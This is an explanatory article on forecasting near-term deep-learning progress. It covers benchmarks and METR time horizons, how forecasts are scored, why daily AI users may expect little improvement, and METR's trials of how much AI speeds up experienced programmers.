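# Forecasting near-term progress in deep learning: daily users, expert predictions and base rates

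## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting progress in deep learning means predicting how capable deep learning systems will become, and how soon. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and is the method behind today's language models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. People have tried to predict the course of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Early forecasters mostly promised too much too soon, but most recent forecasts of test scores have underestimated the pace of progress.

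A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit the data better. Much of the improvement has come from training with more computing power and more data. Training methods have also improved. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Developers have also begun to let models compute for longer when answering. Reasoning models, which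 OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out intermediate working before they reply.

### Several questions that sound like one

A forecast of AI progress can be about test scores, the length of task a system can finish, its usefulness at work, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most intellectual work. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a trial by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its own index of test performance, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Someone who had predicted both record test scores and models fit to take over an Epoch employee's tasks would have been right only about the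 scores.

The definition of AGI also varies between forecasts, so a predicted date means very little without the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", which sounds nearly the same, but its median date was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 median for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

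### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, is a recent example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model of that name scored 98% on it. Once a benchmark is saturated, there is nothing left to forecast about it, so forecasters have turned to measures with no upper limit.

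The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

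If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a task a quarter as long has a chance of 1 / 1.25, or 80%, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. One model's two horizons can therefore be hours apart, and forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

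A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of people without background knowledge of the project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly overstate the length of task that agents manage in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

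Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the time horizon therefore does not always represent the same amount of progress, and fast doublings in the range from about 2 to 30 minutes are weak evidence that later doublings will be equally fast.

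The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another way to deal with saturation. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability and that each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness (how sharply scores rise with capability), then fits all of these jointly. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high value. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and only differences between values are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. Developers can inflate a model's value by tuning it to popular benchmarks. The single number also hides differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Claude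 Fable 5.1 had 167.

Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, a record when Epoch measured it, though GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have since moved to the top. On METR's scale, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. METR warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its researchers addressed this problem again on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

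### Scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecast question means checking what happened against criteria fixed in advance. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, stress that a target must be specific enough for anyone to check without argument. This is harder when the measure itself changes. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its horizons, and Epoch's values shift a little whenever it adds new models or benchmarks, so careful question writers name the version and date of the measurement. Where no measure exists, they sometimes use a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists.

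Most good forecasts are probabilities, which one outcome can hardly refute. Over many questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is too easy a test, because a forecaster can pass it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If three in ten of some set of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

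The usual remedy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Suppose the event happens:

| Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² | 0.81 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² | 0.01 |

A forecaster who always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. More confident forecasts improve on this only if they are right often enough. Someone who says 90% about events of which only 60% occur averages 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%. Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals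 q. Researchers use scores of this kind to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments who are usually not specialists in the field they are forecasting.

A single miss, even one that scores 0.81, is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. A calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events will see at least one happen about 65% of the time. The miss is still some evidence, because a rival who said 50% gave five times as much probability to what happened. But separating skill from luck takes many such comparisons, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

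The shortage is worse than the number of questions suggests, because many AI questions are about the same trend. The ECI works only because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A forecaster who underrates the next generation of models will therefore guess too low on mathematics, coding and science together, which is closer to one error than to three. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n questions whose errors correlate at r carry about as much information on a forecaster's average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For twenty questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two independent questions. The correlation is only illustrative, but a headline such as "experts underestimated progress on most of twenty benchmarks" may rest on very little independent evidence, and so may a forecaster's run of successes.

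### What a forecaster has to beat

A forecaster's score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were, so it should be compared with the score of a simple method on the same questions. The minimum standard is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the present value will persist. A tougher standard is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past rate of change. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster who scores 0.15 when a mechanical extension of the trend scores 0.12 has done worse than the trend, even if 0.15 looks respectable by itself. Events such as a predicted breakthrough have no trend to extend, so forecasts of them are compared with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Statisticians call that set the reference class, and people often disagree about which one to use.

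Trend extrapolation has one famous success in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Most other early forecasts did worse, perhaps because they were about machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a measured trend to extrapolate.

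Straight-line extrapolation depends heavily on where the line starts. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. A line through those two points rises 3 points a year and reaches about 136 in June 2026. The best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the extrapolation barely improved on a no-change forecast of 130. A line from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6) to GPT-5 in August 2025 (150) rises almost 15 points a year and comes within a tenth of a point of Fable 5's score. That precision is partly luck, and nobody had these values at the time. Still, extrapolation failed badly over the period when reasoning models arrived and worked very well afterwards. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and says it roughly coincides with those models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

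Researchers disagree about whether the pace has changed again. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR cautioned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. A forecaster extending a trend at the end of 2026 has to decide how much weight to give METR's estimate.

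Forecasts by people often fall between the two mechanical standards, no change and a continued trend. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's plot, it would be more than 6 hours by then.

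### Dates and distributions

In public debate, people often reduce a forecast to one year, which may be the median or the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the remaining 48% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030. A newspaper that reported this forecast as "AGI in 2028" and called it wrong in January 2029 would have misread it, since the forecaster gave a 72% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028.

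A full probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every period and to "never", avoids most such confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a demanding form of AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the even-odds date to the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians across people rather than one person's beliefs. The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits both the 20% chance that it comes before 2040 and the equal chance that it does not come this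 century.

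## Why people who rely on AI tools may expect little improvement soon

Many people use language models every working day and still doubt that the next models will be much better. These views are consistent, since people can rely on a tool without expecting it to improve quickly, as they do with washing machines. Daily use is excellent evidence of how useful models are now, but poorer evidence of how fast they are improving, because users can only see that by comparing old and new models on the same tasks.

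Users who expect little improvement mostly give four reasons: they see the tools fail firsthand, they see few gains on their everyday tasks, they think the remaining faults come from deep learning itself, and they remember promises the industry didn't keep. By late 2026, forecasts based on these reasons had been inaccurate about programming and mathematics, but rather more accurate about memory and operating a computer.

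### Failures at first hand

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account of language models' failures in his own work. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips worth posting and write essays with him passage by passage. Short tasks like these, with text as both input and output, should suit a language model better than almost anything else. He rated the models five out of ten at them, and the experience led him to expect advanced AI later than he had before.

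Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, had similar trouble with code. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he used coding agents daily, but that as substitutes for an employee "they just don't work". He had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish, and for most of it he found agents "not net useful". He had written his own routine to keep eight processors in step during training, but the agents kept steering him back to the standard component. They also added defensive code he did not want and called outdated functions. They helped with routine code, and with a programming language he knew less well, where he had tests to catch mistakes.

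Karpathy doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, because agents did worst on code unlike anything on the internet, and AI research consists largely of writing such code. Fortune (2025) described the interview as a "sobering assessment". But he thought AGI would take a decade and expected agents to keep improving throughout it, so his forecast was slow only by the industry's standards.

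In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler blamed the user, calling Patel's difficulties a "Skill Issue" to be expected after only a hundred hours. That objection is hard to apply to Karpathy. Another daily user, the programmer Simon Willison, pointed to a difference in definition. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" a day before he heard Karpathy call it the decade of agents, and he noticed that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, a stricter meaning than his own.

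Karpathy then went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent finished in 30 minutes but that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, 2026).

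Other programmers noticed the same change. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a contributor to John D. Cook's blog estimated that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% by early 2026. According to *AI #149* (Zvi, 2026), Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, said it had written every line of code he contributed over thirty days. A year earlier, Claude had struggled to write simple terminal commands. Cherny has an obvious interest in the product, and experiments have shown that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. But Karpathy had no stake in the product and was contradicting his own recent forecast.

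In February he also confirmed his October claim that the agents he was using then did not work. His mistake, at least for coding, was to infer from those failures that progress would be slow. First-hand knowledge of failures goes out of date quickly, and a user who gives up on a task after two bad attempts will not notice when AI tools can do it.

Users can also describe a tool's faults in the same way even after it has improved a great deal. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, published in April 2024, the technology critic Molly White likened AI tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. She found them good at short functions but unable to design a project. In January 2026 Karpathy, who by then was handing most of his programming to agents, compared their errors to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev".

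### Gains on tasks the user does not have

The economist Arnold Kling gives a different reason for doubt in *Is AI Progress Stalling?* (2026). He writes that he does nothing with AI that he could not have done two years earlier. He has heard that models are much better at mathematics, but he has no mathematics problems to solve and no pressing coding project. His attempts to have an agent operate a computer were not worth the effort. He contrasts this with 1994 to 1999, when he ran a commercial web site and new tools let sites do new things every few months. He also sees few independent developers building applications on top of AI, as web and smartphone developers once did. Kling, who is in his seventies, acknowledges that his age may be the reason.

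A daily user's tasks can work like a saturated benchmark, on which models already score near the maximum. If a model handles 95 of a user's 100 weekly requests well, a perfect successor can improve only five. A lawyer who commented on Kling's essay used AI for work that left more room for improvement. He reported a "game changer" about every six months, most recently better drafting and direct access to his files, and he considered the old way of drafting motions obsolete.

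Steady gains can also be too small for one person to notice. A paper by Ali Merali, summarised by Zvi in *AI #151*, found that consultants, data analysts and managers finished tasks 8% faster for each year of progress in the models they used. At that rate, a one-hour task takes about 55 minutes after a year and 51 after two. That would be a large effect across an economy, but few people could detect it in their own week.

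The largest gains have come in areas most users never see. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. In *AI #196*, he also judged AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Someone who uses a model mainly to write emails would have noticed the poor writing but not the progress in mathematics.

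The newest model is not always the most useful one, which adds to the impression that progress has stalled. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. He had written in *AI #188* that this older model made him considerably more productive when it came out. A user who judged progress only by OpenAI's latest release would have missed that improvement.

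Kling's experience is therefore weak evidence about AI progress in general, but it may be a good guide to how much new models will help him. If his tasks stay the same, the next model may well change little for him.

### Faults of method

In August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the more ambitious argument that the remaining faults come from the way developers build these systems, so more of the same will not remove them. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he attributes the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. After GPT-4, larger models and more text brought diminishing returns. Companies turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task and which Newport compares to tuning a car after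 it is built. He expected this to bring better products but no more large leaps in ability. The AI critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, despite higher benchmark scores.

The assumption that tuning brings only small gains is the weak part of the argument, because the reinforcement learning behind much of the later progress in coding and mathematics is itself a form of post-training. Newport's claim that improvements had become more focused is better supported. The new gains have been largest where software can check an answer, and much smaller in writing.

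Patel argues that language models lack continual learning, the ability to gradually add new knowledge to old. A model's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it picks up about a user's preferences disappears when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Developers cannot simply let training continue, because a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

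In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training models on more tasks will not make up for their inability to learn on the job. He describes a conversation between a biologist, who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher, who replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that most jobs involve a hundred such small judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. He considers it impractical to build a training programme for each of them, whereas a human employee learns them from a few remarks.

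Critics disputed how much this matters. In a comment on Patel's first essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that coding agents of the time failed mostly because they were confused or bad at acting independently, problems that better models could fix without learning on the job. He also thought that human learning resembles very efficient reinforcement learning, so the gap was one of degree. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, replied that AI would first automate coding and then speed up research, so an advance Patel expected in 2032 might come by 2028.

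Models may not need to change their weights if they can hold six months of work in the text they read during a session. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, took this possibility seriously in mid-2026 but doubted that it would be enough. Keeping everything in full takes a lot of computing resources, and he thinks people understand more by compressing what they learn. He also explains why agents had improved slowly at operating a computer, even though software can easily check whether an order went through. A developer can run a thousand identical copies of a coding task at once, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

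### A worked example of reliability

Unreliability looks like another fault in the method because it persists with each new model. Simple arithmetic shows why it can persist even while models improve quickly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of finishing the task is p^20.

Suppose also that the task takes a person 60 minutes. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes a total of 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is 30 + 60 × (1 − p^20) minutes.

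| Success per step | 20-step tasks completed | Steps completed half the time | Expected time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 | 68 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | 34 | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 41 minutes |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99% makes one-fifth as many errors, which is a very large improvement. But if a task takes 20 steps and any error makes it fail, nearly one task in five still fails, and the user may reasonably keep calling the model unreliable.

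The last column shows how a small gain can suddenly make a tool usable. At 95% the agent wastes eight minutes per task, so it isn't worth using, but at 98% it saves ten. A model that crosses the break-even point, about 96.6%, will seem to have suddenly started working. Karpathy's change of habits in December 2025 fits this pattern, though nobody measured his agents' error rate. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's first essay, describes the same experience from the user's side, reporting that once its author has worked out how to make AI do something, that problem is solved.

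The third column relates this to METR's time horizon. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A steady percentage fall in errors per step could therefore make the horizon double at regular intervals.

Real errors are not independent, so the exact percentages are not estimates for any actual agent. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which raises their success rate. Other mistakes come from a lasting gap in ability, which would explain why GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. A user with such a task gains nothing by trying again and may see no improvement until a new model closes the gap.

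Karpathy calls the slow part of this process a "march of nines". In his experience, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and Tesla managed two or three such steps in his five years there. This matters most where failures have serious consequences. A person can discard a bad draft, but a car or a payment system has to work almost every time, so better models may take years to become usable in such systems.

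### Missed promises

Karpathy's caution also came from fifteen years of hearing reputable people predict faster progress than occurred. A truck drove itself in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. In about 2014, he took a faultless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars and thought the technology was nearly ready. In late 2025, he still did not consider self-driving finished, because few such cars were on the road and people in remote centres were helping them. He attributed some of the optimism about AI to companies' need to raise money.

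More recent forecasts have also missed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the forecast. Zvi (2026) still called the prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

Missed promises are a good reason to discount the next promise, but they are much weaker evidence about the actual rate of progress. If a company promises a tenfold gain and delivers a threefold one, it has missed its target, but anyone who expected no change was also very wrong. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as having become slightly more useful every month for years, while opinion about it swung between extremes.

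Users also disagree about why AI has not brought the economic change that was promised. In December 2025 Patel rejected the usual explanation, that firms adopt technology slowly. He argued that firms hire skilled immigrants and put them to work at once, and would do the same with an AI that had an employee's abilities. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture by the leader of a Princeton University team that evaluates AI agents, puts more weight on factors other than capability. If Patel is right, a model with the missing abilities would spread quickly, and the slow years before it would be a poor basis for forecasts.

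### Which predictions held

Some of these predictions were due by late 2026, or at least far enough along to judge.

| Prediction | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newport, August 2025: better products, but no more large leaps | Failed in programming and mathematics; closer to right for writing |
| Patel, June 2025: no reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026 | Holding in mid-2026 |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 | Missing in mid-2026, by Patel's account |
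| Karpathy, October 2025: about ten years until agents can replace an employee | Not due until about 2035; coding improved far sooner than he implied |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds of AI doing a small firm's taxes by 2028 and learning on the job like a person by 2032 | Not due |

Newport's forecast failed most clearly. Epoch AI's index rose faster after GPT-5 than it had between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newport's complaint was that benchmark scores were rising without practical gains, so the programmers' reports about their daily work are better evidence against him than the index is. His doubts about the boldest claims of technology executives have held up better. Amodei, for example, had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that period has years left.

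Patel's bet on computer use looks like the best of the sceptical forecasts. Douglas and a colleague had told him that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an agent to do their taxes and have it collect the receipts, chase the invoices and file the return. In December 2025 Patel also predicted that some company would release a product in 2026 that it called continual learning. That would make a poor forecast question, since a company could make it come true just by giving a product that name. His more substantial claim was that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years.

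AI models don't yet meet Karpathy's standard of being able to replace an employee, judging by Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, listed the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Kling asked whether progress was stalling but gave no date or measure, so there is no way to test whether he was right.

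In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. On 13 November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics over the previous three months had persuaded him that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers and then speed up the remaining progress.

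A reader named Jim, who uses AI all day in his job, objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he also uses the tools daily, and that their inability to learn does limit how productive they are. Both may be describing their experience correctly, but Patel's new forecast depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like Jim's job, and neither can find that out from daily use.

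## Experiments on how people judge AI's help and its growth

People who rely on AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them and, even with accurate measurements, how fast it will improve. In one trial, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In older psychology experiments, people who saw the start of a compounding series greatly underestimated its later values.

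### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

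Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes a reviewer asked for. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, longer code or smaller tasks could not inflate measured productivity, as they could in earlier field studies.

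The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered payment for accuracy. The table converts all the answers to the time a task would take with AI if it took an hour without it.

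| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The experts had some reason for optimism, since earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, whose code resembles a lot of the code that models learn from.

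The confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so the slowdown is uncertain. The developers' misjudgement is better supported, because even the favourable end of the interval, 2% longer, is far from their estimate of 20% shorter. They still knew roughly which tasks were long, since their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster. The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen.

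Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have overused it, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and one developer who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time estimated that AI had saved him three hours. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or small new projects. Some of the 16 developers probably did work faster with AI.

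### The follow-up and the missing developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It again assigned tasks at random but cut the pay to $50 an hour. The 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by 18% for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more), with both intervals including zero.

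METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably made this worse. Another participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

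A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will measure 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an outside commentator, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the trial as a whole. The commentator did not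 offer the 20% figure as a best guess.

The lower-bound argument holds only if developers who refuse to work without AI are at least partly right about how much it helps them. The first trial is a reason for caution, because its participants also believed that AI sped them up and were wrong. Developers' refusal to work without the tools is good evidence that they value them, but much weaker evidence of how much time they save.

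The change among returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is probably too large to be sampling error alone. But only 10 of the original 16 returned, for a third of the pay, and they could choose which tasks to submit. If the same people had done comparable tasks under the same conditions, the change would be some of the best evidence of practical progress during 2025.

### Exponential growth bias

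Forecasting also requires judging growth. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so each gain is larger than the last. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, often by projecting it in equal steps.

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. The first four months add one hour. Someone who expects every later period to add one hour as well will soon be far too low:

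| Time from the start | Doubling every four months | Adding one hour every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |

The length grows eightfold in a year, but the equal-step forecast gives fourfold growth. The two forecasts are close enough in the first eight months that rough measurements might not distinguish them.

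In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the classic experiment on how people judge growth. They showed participants a few years of a rapidly growing pollution index and asked them to estimate its 1979 value by intuition. Ninety percent gave an answer below half the correct value.

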